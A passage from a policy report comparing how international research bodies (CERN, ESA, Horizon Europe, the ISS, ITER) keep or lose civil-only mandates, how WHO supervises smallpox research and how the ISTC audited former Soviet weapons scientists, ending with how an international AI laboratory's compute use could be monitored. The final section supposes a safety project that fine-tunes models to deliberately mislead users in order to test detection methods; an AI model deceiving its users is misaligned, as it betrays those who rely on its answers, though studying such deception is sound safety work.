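### Why one rule held and two gave way

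Largely the same European governments belong to all three organisations, and all three faced the same war, so comparing them is more useful than comparing three unrelated cases.

| | CERN | ESA | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No work for military requirements | Exclusively peaceful purposes | Exclusive focus on civil applications |
| Military value of the field | Low | High | High in some areas, such as drones and AI |
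| Demand for defence work since 2022 | Little sign of any | Strong | Strong |
| Who else could do the work | National weapons laboratories | National agencies, but none with ESA's reach | European Defence Fund |
| How members change the text | Every state must accept | Every state must accept | Majorities in Parliament and among governments |
| Outcome | Unchanged | New reading, same text | Text amended for one part |

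Whether governments wanted military work seems to have mattered most. ESA's history is the best evidence for this, because the wording of its rule stayed the same and its defence programme began only after governments' wishes changed. Governments are also more likely to want military work from a body whose research has military value. Nobody asked CERN to contribute to rearmament after 2022, presumably because a collider would not have helped.

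Governments also turned to ESA because it was good at its job. France and Germany have capable space agencies, but Parsonson points out that each works within a national mandate. The EU's own space agency works across the EU but relies on ESA's engineers. Governments that wanted a joint system therefore had no alternative to ESA. The Defence Fund did give them an alternative to Horizon Europe, but they still opened part of Horizon Europe, so an alternative may delay the pressure on a civil-only rule without removing it.

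The wording of each rule affected how it changed more than whether it changed. ESA could interpret "peaceful" more broadly because the word was already ambiguous. "Exclusive focus on civil applications" leaves much less room for reinterpretation, so officials who wanted to buy shares in a maker of missile defences needed a new law. CERN's clause is about as clear because it refers to military requirements, which include defensive radar as well as bombs.

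Ease of amendment also affected how the rules changed. ESA's Convention is as hard to amend as CERN's, but that didn't preserve the original meaning of ESA's clause. It may even have encouraged reinterpretation, because a formal amendment would have given every national parliament a chance to object. The EU could change its text quickly and did so openly. A rule that is both vague and hard to amend is thus the most likely to drift in meaning, since members can agree on a new reading more easily than they can change the words.

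A civil-only rule that eventually gives way can still shape an institution's staff, partners and reputation for a long time. ESA went fifty years before it started an openly defence-related programme, and for roughly half that time it seems to have avoided the subject almost entirely. Horizon Europe and its predecessor funded only civil research for twelve years.

### What an AI laboratory could expect

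Military demand for AI is already strong, and AI is on the EU's new list of dual-use technologies for which companies can get funding. In this respect, an international AI laboratory would start out much more like ESA than CERN. If it became the only place where European governments could get a certain kind of model, they would have the same reason to turn to it as they had with ESA.

EFAI, the new European laboratory, could face this soon. All seven of its founding states, including Poland, belong to ESA. If its statutes promise only "peaceful purposes", someone will probably point out that the meaning of that phrase was already settled in Bremen. Under that reading, software that defends military networks or identifies tanks in satellite images would be allowed. A clause modelled on CERN's would be much harder to reinterpret, especially if it also barred funding from defence ministries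 and required members to vote publicly on any exception. The members could still repeal it, but researchers and partner countries would know before the work began and could leave.

A laboratory that included rivals such as the United States and China might keep its rule longer. ESA's members are mostly allies, so they could agree that one another's military satellites were defensive. American and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept that the other side's AI was defensive. Each country would have a reason to block the other's military projects, much as Britain blocked fusion research at CERN. But the same distrust would make the laboratory harder to found, and none of the three European cases shows how such a body would behave.

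These cases also don't show whether a clear civil-only rule would last in a field that armies badly want if every member had to agree to change it, which is what the founders of an AI laboratory would most need to know. CERN has a clear rule, but armies do not need its field. ESA worked in a field that armies do need, but its rule was vague. Horizon Europe had a clear rule, but lawmakers could amend it by majority.

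A larger sample could help answer that. Researchers could collect the civil-only rules of international laboratories, funding agencies and universities, and record how clear each rule was, how hard it was to change, and how long after the first serious military request defence work began. Germany would be a good place to start, because dozens of its universities have adopted civil clauses, and in 2024 the state of Bavaria banned them at its universities. If clear rules lasted much longer than vague ones under similar pressure, careful drafting would be worth a long negotiation. If even the clear rules failed within a few years, the founders of an AI laboratory would do better to assume that military work will come eventually and decide in advance who would supervise it.

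## Who decides whether a project is within the mandate

ESA's members interpreted their own treaty when they accepted that "peaceful purposes" could include defence, and no court reviewed their reading. International law limits what an international organisation may do, but it usually lets the member governments interpret and apply those limits. Who may interpret an AI laboratory's mandate would therefore matter about as much as its wording.

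### What the law requires

A state has general powers, but an international organisation has only the powers that its members gave it for particular purposes. Lawyers call this the principle of speciality. An act outside those powers is *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), and members can object that it is invalid. Because no treaty can list everything, an organisation also has implied powers, which its treaty does not mention but it needs to do its job. For example, a laboratory set up by treaty to test AI models could buy chips even if the treaty did not mention buying them.

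The International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, ruled on the limits of the World Health Organization's (WHO) mandate in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The WHO had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court found, by 11 votes to 3, that it could not answer. It accepted that the WHO could study what nuclear weapons do to people and prepare for attacks. But the injuries would be the same whether an attack was legal or illegal, so the WHO did not need to settle the legal question to do its work.

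The last of the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution is to take "all necessary action" to attain its objective of better health. The Court held that even this did not let the WHO take up every subject that affects health, because the idea of a specialised agency would then mean very little. By the same reasoning, an AI safety laboratory could study how models find flaws in software, but it probably couldn't rule on whether a particular state's cyberattack was legal.

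The WHO's assembly had approved the question by the required majority, but the Court said that a correctly conducted vote cannot authorise something outside an organisation's powers. It also did not treat the vote as evidence of what the WHO's constitution meant. Judges consider how members have applied a treaty if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning, but this was a single resolution and some members had opposed it.

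A mandate can drift when members don't object. ESA's officials, for example, treated members' silence about earlier military uses as agreement. A government that wants to keep an AI laboratory's mandate narrow should therefore object on the record to the first doubtful project, even if it is small.

The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) is much more favourable to organisations. The General Assembly had asked whether the costs of UN forces in the Congo and the Middle East were expenses of the organisation, which all members had to share. The Court decided by nine votes to five that they were. When the UN can reasonably claim that an action serves one of its stated purposes, the Court presumes that the action is within the UN's powers. The Court also noted that the drafters of the UN Charter had rejected proposals to give it the final say on what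 the Charter means. Each UN organ must therefore judge its own competence, at least at first.

The Court added that even an unauthorised act may legally bind an organisation to outsiders. An AI laboratory that signed a contract for a forbidden project might still have to pay the supplier.

The opinion was only advisory, and it did not end the argument. United Nations records show that one speaker in the budget committee's later debate welcomed that some delegations had changed their minds and accepted the opinion, but a delegate at another meeting still called the financing a violation of the Charter.

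The two opinions leave most disputes to the members. An organisation's powers have limits that a majority vote cannot remove, but the law presumes that the organisation has stayed within them, and there is seldom a body that can check. In 1996 the Court examined the WHO's mandate only because its power to answer the WHO's request for an opinion depended on it. If the WHO had instead begun a study of the legality of nuclear weapons, a member state would have had to start a formal dispute before a judge considered the matter.

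An AI laboratory would probably have even less access to the Court. Only the UN's own bodies and agencies that the General Assembly has authorised can ask for an advisory opinion. Member states could bring a dispute about the laboratory to the Court if its founding treaty allowed it, as CERN's does, or if they agreed to do so when the dispute arose. A laboratory founded as a company or foundation under national law, as EFAI might be, would answer to national courts instead.

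### Three ways to assign the decision

The most common arrangement is a vote of the member states, as at CERN and ESA. This gives every government a say and lets the council weigh the details of a project that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. But the governments that want a project also judge whether the mandate allows it.

The partners in the International Space Station let each partner judge whether the use of its own modules was peaceful, because they could not agree on what "peaceful" meant. When President Reagan announced the project in 1984, American officials repeatedly assured the other partners that the Defense Department had no use for the station. The United States reversed its position in late 1986, according to Spradling's *Military Use of the International Space Station*, which reports that the most common explanation was an interest in using the station for missile defence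 research. Canada, Japan and the European governments had presented the station to their voters as a civil project, and the dispute nearly ended the negotiations. Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, writes that the negotiators settled on letting each partner decide shortly before the first agreement, in 1988.

The 1998 agreement, which brought in Russia, kept this solution. Its text, included in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), describes a civil station for peaceful purposes and lets the partner that provides a part of the station "determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes" (Article 9(3)(b)). But a partner can't use this power to deny others resources from the station's infrastructure, such as electricity. Europe can therefore refuse an experiment in its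 own module, but the United States can't cut the power to a European experiment by calling it military.

In practice, this arrangement has allowed military research. In May 2026 the US Space Test Program launched STP-H11, a package of five experiments to be mounted on the outside of Columbus, Europe's laboratory module. Space Systems Command's *DoW Space Test Program launches dual missions to ISS* (2026) explains that a US defence department board had prioritised four of them. One of these, from the US Army's space and missile defence command, uses machine learning to calibrate antennas on the ground. ExecutiveGov reports that a similar package had already gone to Columbus. Europe had the right to judge whether these uses of its module were peaceful, and presumably decided they were.

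A partner that judges for itself can also choose its own definition. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 709* allows the International Space Station to be used only for peaceful purposes, but the United States takes "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive". Petras warned in *Military use of the International Space Station* that the partners remained divided over the phrase "peaceful purposes" and that it was unclear how far one partner could restrict another's military activities. Yet Ferrazzani and Farand (2014), in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*, still considered the agreement an appropriate tool more than 25 years after the partners concluded it. Both assessments seem fair, because the ambiguity could make a serious dispute worse but has also allowed governments with incompatible definitions to share a station.

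The seven parties to the ITER fusion project, which include the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a general rule and left a policy to be worked out later (the agreement is reproduced with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement*, 2006). Article 20 requires ITER and its members to use any material, equipment or technology from the project "solely for peaceful purposes". They may not pass it to anyone else for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful uses. ITER's Council must also "establish a policy supporting peaceful uses and non-proliferation" by unanimous vote.

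Article 20 goes further than CERN's military clause because it covers what governments do with the technology at home, but members may freely use anything they developed independently. That exception would be a problem in AI, because a government could easily claim that its own researchers had already thought of a training method.

The article does not define "peaceful" or set a deadline for the policy, which must have made it easier for rival governments to sign. The reactor is still under construction, so the members have not yet had to apply the rule to results from a working machine.

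| | CERN | Space Station | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a doubtful project | The Council | The partner that provides the module | The Council, guided by its policy |
| Vote needed | Two-thirds of all members for a new programme | None | Unanimity for the policy; weighted voting on the annual programme if members can't agree |
| If members still disagree | International Court of Justice | Consultation, then arbitration if they agree to it | Mediation, then arbitration if they agree to it |
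| Changing the treaty's main text | Every member must accept | Every member must accept | Every member must accept |

### A request to test models for cyber defence

Suppose an international AI laboratory has a mandate to do research for peaceful purposes and to publish its results. A member country's cyber-defence agency asks it to test whether the laboratory's newest model can detect flaws in network software that both hospitals and the country's armed forces use. The agency will pay for the test but wants the laboratory to keep any flaws secret until engineers have fixed them.

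If the laboratory works like CERN, its director takes the request to the council. The agency's government argues that protecting networks is peaceful and that testing models is part of the laboratory's job. Opponents reply that the armed forces' networks are a military matter and that secrecy conflicts with the laboratory's duty to publish. The council could approve the test for hospitals only, but the armed forces would still benefit because they run the same software.

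Suppose two-thirds of the members approve the whole request. The states that lost the vote can cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion to argue that a majority cannot extend the mandate, but the Court's 1962 presumption favours the laboratory. If the treaty has a clause like CERN's, those states can take the dispute to the Court. The cyber test might be finished before the Court rules, since the test might take a few weeks and the WHO waited almost three years for its answer.

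Under the Space Station's arrangement, each member would own the computing centre it provided. If the agency's own country had a centre, that country could declare the test peaceful and run it there, and no other member could stop it. If the agency needed a centre in another country, that country would decide. The agency would probably get its test as long as one member with a centre was willing to host it.

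The model is harder to fit into this arrangement. Each module of the station has an owner, but an international staff might build the model using chips from several countries, and someone could run the test elsewhere with a copy. Founders who borrowed Article 9 would therefore need another rule on who may copy the model and what they may do with the copy.

They would also need to decide whether the host country is responsible for what remote users ask the model to do. Gantt describes a similar problem at Intelsat, an international satellite network whose agreement barred military use of some specialised services but not of its ordinary public service. The public service carried government and private messages, and in practice nobody could tell them apart. A host would find it just as hard to tell an army's request to check software from a hospital's.

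Under an article like ITER's, the outcome depends on whether the council has written a policy. If the policy allows defensive tests only if the laboratory reports every flaw to the software's maker, the director can reply within days. The agency then has to accept that condition or withdraw.

The members might be unable to agree on a policy, because the agency's government could veto a strict one and its rivals could veto a permissive one. ITER's Council needs unanimity to adopt the policy, but it can approve the annual programme and budget by a vote weighted by each member's contribution. A group of large contributors might therefore include the cyber test in next year's programme without a policy. Other members could object that this violated the treaty, but they could not force the matter into arbitration.

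### What would make a limit harder to loosen

Unanimity is the obvious safeguard, but ESA's history shows that it must apply to interpreting the mandate as well as amending it. The treaty could require a unanimous council vote to approve any project that a member challenges as outside the mandate. This would also close the gap in ITER's voting rules. However, one hostile or stubborn government could then block any project it disliked. A reasonable compromise would be to require several members to support a challenge before unanimity applied, though allies could still organise one together.

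An outside reviewer would make it harder for members to excuse themselves. ITER's Council appoints an independent assessor every two years, who has full access to staff, books and records and takes instructions from no member. But the assessor examines whether management is effective and reports only to the Council, which decides what the assessment covers. To protect an AI laboratory's mandate, the treaty itself would have to require a review of disputed projects and at least a public summary.

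Such a reviewer could be useful even without the power to stop a project. In the cyber-defence case, the council would find it awkward to approve the test after an independent expert had called it military. An arbitrator's binding decision would be stronger, but governments might refuse to let an outsider decide questions of national security. The reviewer would also have to see the flaws and the model's abilities, so each appointment would add another person who could leak that information.

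Expiry dates are safer on exceptions to a limit than on the limit itself. Horizon Europe's civil-only rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it for each programme. By contrast, if the council allowed cyber-defence testing for one year, supporters would have to win another vote to continue it, or the original limit would return.

ITER's agreement runs for 35 years. The Council can extend it only by unanimous vote, for no more than ten years in total, and only if the extension would not change the nature of ITER's activities. A similar condition in an AI laboratory's treaty would prevent members from using a routine renewal to change the nature of the laboratory's work.

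Scheduled reviews are a gentler option. The Space Station's partners agreed to meet every three years, starting in 1999, to discuss their cooperation. For an AI laboratory, such meetings would be a chance to correct definitions that no longer made sense, but they would also give any government that wanted to loosen the limit a predictable time to try.

### Keeping up with the technology

These safeguards slow changes that the laboratory may badly need. The European Commission dates the start of ITER's intergovernmental negotiations to November 2001, five years before the parties signed. The Space Station's partners signed their first agreement in September 1988, but it did not enter into force until January 1992, and then only between the United States and Japan.

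A compute cap could become outdated during a negotiation that long. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's team cites, a cap set on the first day would allow, five years later, models that had originally needed 243 (3⁵) times the capped amount of compute.

Founders can avoid some of this by putting only the purpose and the voting rules in the main treaty, and the technical details in an annex. The Space Station agreement lists the station's parts in an annex, which governments can change by written agreement without ratification. An AI laboratory's annex could contain the compute cap, the approved tests and the conditions for defensive work, and a council could update it in months. But the council could weaken these rules just as easily, and they may determine most of what the laboratory does.

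One option is to make the mandate easier to tighten than to loosen. A simple majority could lower the compute cap or suspend a type of project, while raising the cap or allowing a new type would require unanimity. The laboratory could then react quickly to a new danger, but it might also accumulate restrictions that no longer served a purpose because one member refused to lift them. For example, a council might suspend all work on software flaws after an accident, then be unable to resume it when hospitals needed help with cyber defence.

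Some changes would not clearly tighten or loosen the mandate. If the council replaced the compute cap with tests of what a model can do, the new rule might allow some projects that the cap had blocked and block others that the cap had allowed. The treaty would have to specify which vote applies to such changes, or the members would argue about that too.

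## Supervising research project by project: smallpox and former weapons scientists

A treaty can specify who approves a project without giving anyone a way to find out what the researchers then do. CERN, ESA and the EU's research programme rely mostly on budgets, applicants' declarations and published results to monitor research. Outsiders have examined research much more closely in two fields. WHO reviews every project that uses live smallpox virus. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow paid former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work, on condition that auditors could visit them and check their records.

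### Why two laboratories still have smallpox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). Vaccination wiped out the disease, and its eradication was officially confirmed in 1980 (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 1999). Only two laboratories may still keep the virus, variola: one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

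The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, decided in 1996 and again in 1999 that the two laboratories should destroy their stocks, but it has repeatedly postponed the date. Its *Smallpox eradication* (2002) allowed "further, temporary, retention" on the understanding that research would have definite goals, a time limit and regular reviews. A 2007 resolution added inspections every two years and a "major review" of the research in 2010. The South-North Development Monitor remarked at the time that nobody had explained what a major review involved.

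After that review, in 2011, the Assembly repeated that the stocks should be destroyed once research crucial to improving the response to an outbreak was complete. In 2024 it endorsed keeping them, and according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* it will reconsider the question in 2029 or sooner. The temporary permission of 2002 could therefore last 27 years or more.

CERN's physicists may do any research within their field, but researchers at the CDC and VECTOR need WHO's permission for each project that uses live variola. They have to show that the work is essential for public health and that it couldn't be done with another virus.

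### How a proposal gets approved

WHO set up an advisory committee on variola, the virus that causes smallpox, in 1999. Its members come from all WHO regions, and outside scientists advise them. Hutson, who heads the CDC branch that studies variola and related viruses, describes the review process from the laboratory's side in *Report on work with live variola virus*, a set of slides from about late 2023. The committee votes every year on all work with the live virus. Applicants point to good results with a related virus, explain why they now need variola itself, and mention any request from the US drug regulator, which sometimes wants a product tested against live variola.

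The committee handles few enough projects to read each one properly. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the committee assessed 10 continuing projects in 2018 and that WHO's secretariat approved them. When Hutson spoke, the CDC alone had eight approved projects: two on diagnostic tests, two on vaccines, three on treatments and one on a mouse model.

Some of this work seems to need variola. Hutson describes a company that was developing a treatment from a mixture of antibodies and got conflicting results in animals infected with related viruses. Tests against variola showed that one of the antibodies worked poorly, and the company chose its final pair partly on that evidence. The first approved smallpox drug, tecovirimat, also came out of the programme in 2018. The CDC tested a safer vaccine, Jynneos, against the live virus at the regulator's request. Americans received more than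 a million doses of that vaccine when mpox, a related disease, spread in 2022.

What counts as essential has changed, though. In 2018 most committee members saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond the studies already approved, and they disagreed about diagnostic tests. By late 2023 the committee had approved a new project on an mRNA vaccine. The mpox outbreak was a reason for the project, since some vaccinated people had caught mpox and one of the two existing vaccines was unsuitable for many patients. But the Assembly had kept the virus to prepare for smallpox, and a different disease was now helping to justify the research.

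The most recent report on the committee's page covers its 26th meeting, in November 2024. According to WHO's summary, the committee advised continuing research on mRNA vaccines, developing more antiviral drugs at both laboratories, and using as little live virus as possible in work on rapid tests. The committee was worried about drug resistance, which had appeared in a few mpox patients after long treatment with tecovirimat.

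Three health and development groups had complained years earlier that the number of projects was rising. In the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, they argued that it should have been "declining towards zero", because the 2011 review had found the research close to finished. The groups wanted the virus destroyed, and the mpox outbreak has since weakened their claim that little research remained to do. But they had identified a limitation of reviewing projects one at a time. A committee can approve a series of reasonable proposals, each leading to the next, and the programme then has no natural end.

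### Limits on the virus's DNA

WHO has separate rules for fragments of variola DNA because they are useful to scientists outside the CDC and VECTOR. No other laboratory may hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome, and nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce live virus from DNA. These rules require much less judgement than the test of public health need, because an official can check a percentage without deciding whether an experiment is worthwhile.

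The 20 per cent figure came from the advisory committee, which also wanted to let researchers alter the virus. Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* reported that the committee had voted to allow a fluorescent marker gene, which would speed up drug testing. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported that some researchers found at least two of the committee's other recommendations controversial. Campaigners objected to any engineering of smallpox, and the Assembly's 2007 resolution told WHO's Director-General to make sure that the research involved none, according to a comment published with GMWatch's *Open letter on destruction of small pox virus stocks* (2011).

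Governments thus overruled their expert advisers and chose the stricter rule. The rule is simple, but it may keep researchers using the dangerous live virus in some experiments where a substitute would have worked. Hutson lists a related virus carrying a variola gene among the possible substitutes, but WHO does not permit it. Hutson also notes that the altered virus could turn out more harmful than expected.

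The DNA rules are only recommendations, and WHO relies on governments to put them into national law or safety guidelines. Some governments have done more than recommended. In January 2014, South Africa destroyed its cloned fragments in front of WHO staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses.

### What the inspectors look at

WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists 15 inspections between March 2009 and May 2026, eight at the CDC and seven at VECTOR. Independent experts from several countries carry them out, and WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details. In 2019 the same team inspected both laboratories, using a laboratory risk management standard with 16 headings. This helps reassure each government that the other's laboratory is inspected in the same way.

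The inspectors usually arrive after staff have shut the laboratory down and decontaminated it for annual maintenance. This lets them enter areas that are hard to reach when people are handling live virus, but they see little of the research itself. The laboratories also know about the visits in advance. In April 2019, WHO announced the exact dates of an inspection in Atlanta more than six weeks beforehand.

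This timing suits an inspection of safety and security, which is what the Assembly asked for. It would work less well for finding an unauthorised experiment, which a dishonest laboratory could probably hide more easily than a safety fault. The advisory committee depends largely on the two laboratories' own reports to learn what research they have done with the virus and what stocks they hold.

WHO has not always kept to the two-year schedule. It lists no inspection at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic must account for some of the delay, but inspectors returned to Atlanta in May 2022, 17 months before they went back to VECTOR. WHO can't send a team to a state laboratory without that state's cooperation.

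Its penalties are mild, and any fine or prison sentence would have to come from national law. Inspectors grade each problem by urgency and ask the laboratory to correct it. After the 2017 inspection in Atlanta, WHO requested an action plan within 30 days and stated that the CDC remained responsible for safe storage and work. WHO (2026) reports that this year's inspection there found nothing that needed immediate correction, though the team again asked for a plan. Criticism in a published report is embarrassing, but the advisory committee's power to refuse support for a laboratory's next project is probably the more serious threat.

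### Forgotten vials and a virus made from scratch

In June 2014, staff at a US government site found 16 vials, decades old, whose labels or contents suggested smallpox. Police and federal agents helped move them to the CDC's high-security laboratory in July, according to a CDC statement carried by Infection Control Today. Six of the vials contained smallpox virus that could still grow, including one strain that nobody had catalogued. The CDC sequenced the samples and then destroyed them with WHO witnesses present.

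Live smallpox had been sitting in a third place for more than thirty years, in a country with one of the two authorised laboratories. WHO inspects the stocks that governments declare, and nobody had known about these, so the inspectors had no reason to visit. They had not missed anything at the sites they did visit. The find showed that the official list included only the stocks people remembered, although nobody seems to have used the vials, and the authorities dealt with them quickly and openly once they turned up.

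The other failure was about knowledge. In March 2017 the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had made horsepox virus from scratch in a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox belongs to the same family as variola. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) calls this the first such synthesis of a virus in that family and argues that it brought the return of smallpox closer, because it suggested that someone could make variola without access to either official stock.

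In 2015 an expert group told WHO that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. WHO reported the group's view that recreating the virus would become easier and cheaper, perhaps even in small laboratories with poor safety. WHO revised its rules on variola DNA in January 2016. Later that year the advisory committee heard about the horsepox work, months before the public did. The committee had no power to stop the work because its rules covered variola, and horsepox is a different virus.

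Nobody was penalized, because nobody had broken a rule. A rule that judged research by its purpose would also have allowed the work, because its aim was a safer vaccine. A review board with authority over the whole virus family might have asked whether the vaccine justified showing that the synthesis was possible. But that board would also have had to review much harmless work on related viruses, in many more than two laboratories.

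### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. When it collapsed in 1991, many scientists at these institutes lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A sister centre in Kyiv followed a year later.

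The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made the most thorough outside examination of how the two centres supervised their scientists. Its report *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) covers the projects that the State Department paid for. By the end of 2000, these 590 projects at 431 institutes had employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists on subjects such as cancer drugs, reactor safety and cleaning up pollution.

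The scientists' own government had to approve each proposal and certify their weapons experience. The centre then sent the proposal to the funders. In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked it for conflicts with American policy and considered whether the results could help anyone build weapons, while outside scientists judged its quality. The officials normally turned down a team if fewer than half its members were senior weapons scientists, since the programme was meant for them. Finally, the funders' representatives on the centre's board decided together which projects to pay for.

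The check for military uses was stricter than the EU's civil-only test, which looks at the intended use. Officials rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They found biology harder to judge, because offensive and defensive research often look alike. They also worried that even a peaceful project might keep open a weapons institute that would otherwise have closed for lack of money.

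Most rejected proposals were turned down for lack of money, not because they looked suspicious. Before a board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met its criteria, but it could afford only 31. The shortage let supervisors choose the safest and most useful projects and attach conditions. They sometimes required a team to work with an American partner or accept extra oversight. No money was due until both sides had signed a detailed work plan.

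### How the funders followed the money

The centres paid scientists directly, into their personal bank accounts, so an institute's director couldn't keep the wages or spend them on the institute's other work. The institute itself received up to 10 per cent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine, so losing that income would have hurt them financially.

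Each quarter the institute sent a financial report, and the centre paid only after checking it. At least once during a project, the centre's staff spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with the accounts, and looked at experiments, prototypes or data. Staff also had informal contact with the teams about once a week, and a Western scientist worked with each American-funded project. Most of the centre's monitoring staff were Russians or Ukrainians, many of them former weapons scientists, so they would have understood the work they were inspecting. Managers from the funding countries oversaw them.

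The State Department also sent auditors from the Pentagon's contract audit agency, who carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. Technical experts joined 44 of these to judge whether the results matched the hours that scientists had claimed, since accountants can check that a timesheet is complete but can't tell how long the laboratory work took.

GAO examined 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the centres were following these procedures. Most of the problems monitoring had uncovered were small. One scientist in Ukraine charged for time he had spent in hospital and paid the money back. Others reported the hours budgeted for them rather than the hours they had worked, although the experts thought most had worked longer than they claimed. In the most serious case, scientists on two projects at a Russian institute couldn't prove that they had done the work. The State Department stopped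 funding new projects at that institute until the problem was resolved.

These penalties were modest, but the funders could apply them quickly because they didn't need a court or an international vote. Suspending the whole institute also gave its director a reason to check the timesheets.

### The rest of the working year

The auditors' rights applied only to the hours the centre paid for. In 2000, most of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent less than half the year on those projects.

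| Days worked in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51–100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101–150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151–200 | 447 | 7% |
| More than 200 | 207 | 3% |

The centres counted 220 days as full-time. Using the midpoint of each band gives an average of roughly 70 days, about a third of a working year. Some of these people may also have worked on projects paid for by Europe or Japan, but for a large part of the year the American funders did not know what most of them were doing.

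The agreements did not forbid other weapons work either, so a Russian physicist could spend the morning on a reactor safety project and the afternoon on nuclear weapons research for his institute. Auditors could not see the institute's other records, so they couldn't rule out that someone else was paying a scientist for the same hours. They also had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and American officials told GAO that this gave people a chance to cover up problems.

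Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Defence Ministry had submitted no proposals, and the funders had no way to reach their scientists. These may well have been the institutes the funders most wanted to see. GAO also found that the State Department could not check for itself whether participants had weapons experience. The centres paid about five times the average Russian wage, which gave institutes an obvious reason to describe as many of their staff as possible as weapons scientists.

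Estimates of the number of such scientists ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the 9,700 on American-funded projects could have been between an eighth and a third of the total. The State Department replied, based on anecdotal evidence, that all the funders together had probably reached about half. It considered tracking scientists outside the projects impractical but said it stayed in touch with many of them.

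These gaps matter less because the programme's main aim was to make scientists less likely to sell their skills abroad, and a good second income could do that whatever they did with the rest of their time. It was harder to prove that the programme worked, since auditors could confirm that a biologist had spent 70 days on a vaccine but not that she would refuse an offer from Iran. A White House assessment of 2004, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, gave the State Department's programme full marks for purpose and 60 per cent for results. The following year officials planned to review how they measured its effect on scientists' attitudes.

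Close review also slowed the work. GAO later reported that a similar US Energy Department programme had large amounts of unspent money, partly because proposals had to pass several rounds of review.

Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, and the centre later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. By then Russia was much richer than in 1992 and could pay its own scientists. The funders' right to visit Russian institutes came with the projects they paid for, so it depended on Russia's willingness to accept their money and ended as the projects did.

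### When supervision this close is possible

The two systems are easier to compare side by side.

| | Live smallpox virus | Former weapons scientists |
|---|---|---|
| What supervisors watched | Every project with live virus; safety at two laboratories | Hours, spending and results on funded projects |
| Who watched | WHO's advisory committee and visiting experts | The centres' staff, Western partners, auditors |
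| Penalty | Published criticism; possible refusal of further projects | Repayment; no new projects for the institute |
| What escaped | Undeclared vials; work on related viruses | Scientists' other work; institutes that never applied |

WHO could be thorough because it had only two sites to visit and about ten projects to review. The ISTC and its sister centre dealt with hundreds of institutes, and the State Department's auditors could examine only a sample. If the smallpox programme had spread to fifty laboratories, WHO would also have had to examine only a sample, or send far more inspectors than it ever has.

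Smallpox virus is also extremely rare. Scientists who wanted to work with it had to go through one of two laboratories, and therefore through WHO, which could control access despite having no police and few penalties. The forgotten vials weakened this control slightly because they were a third source. Synthesis weakens it much more because it could let scientists make the virus without an existing sample. Supervisors might be able to control an AI laboratory in a similar way through its access to chips, although there are millions of them.

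The ISTC had no scarce material to control, so it supervised research through funding. This worked at hundreds of sites and let the funders see bank payments, timesheets and notebooks that no weapons institute would normally have shown to foreigners. Paying individuals directly was especially useful, because it gave each scientist a personal reason to keep honest records. But the funders learned only about the work they paid for, which took up at most about a third of most scientists' time. To learn about the rest, they would have had to employ the scientists full-time under contracts that barred other research.

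## How the work of an AI laboratory could be monitored

The auditors who visited former Soviet weapons institutes could examine only the work that their funders paid for. An international AI laboratory could open far more of its work to inspection, because its members would own the chips and employ the researchers full-time. How much supervisors would learn depends on the checks they make at each stage of a project.

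Suppose the laboratory is allowed to do only safety research, and a team asks to use 1,000 chips for 30 days to study deception. The team plans to fine-tune open-weight models (train them a little further) so that they deliberately mislead their users, and then run the models to find out which tests expose the deception. It does not plan to train a new model from scratch.

### Turning approval into a compute allowance

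Reviewers first decide whether the project counts as safety research. Monitoring can only show whether the team then does what the reviewers approved, so the proposal has to name the models, data, methods and measures of success. Permission to "study deception in large models" would cover almost any experiment, and inspectors would have nothing to compare the records with.

The laboratory then gives the project an account in its scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. Once the team has used up its allowance, the scheduler rejects its jobs. Barnett describes a similar limit on compute in general, with a budget that renews at fixed intervals or after an audit. The team might get 100,000 chip-hours at first, and the rest after an inspector has compared its first experiments with the proposal.

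If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for EFAI's chips, the full allowance comes to

1,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 720,000 chip-hours

720,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

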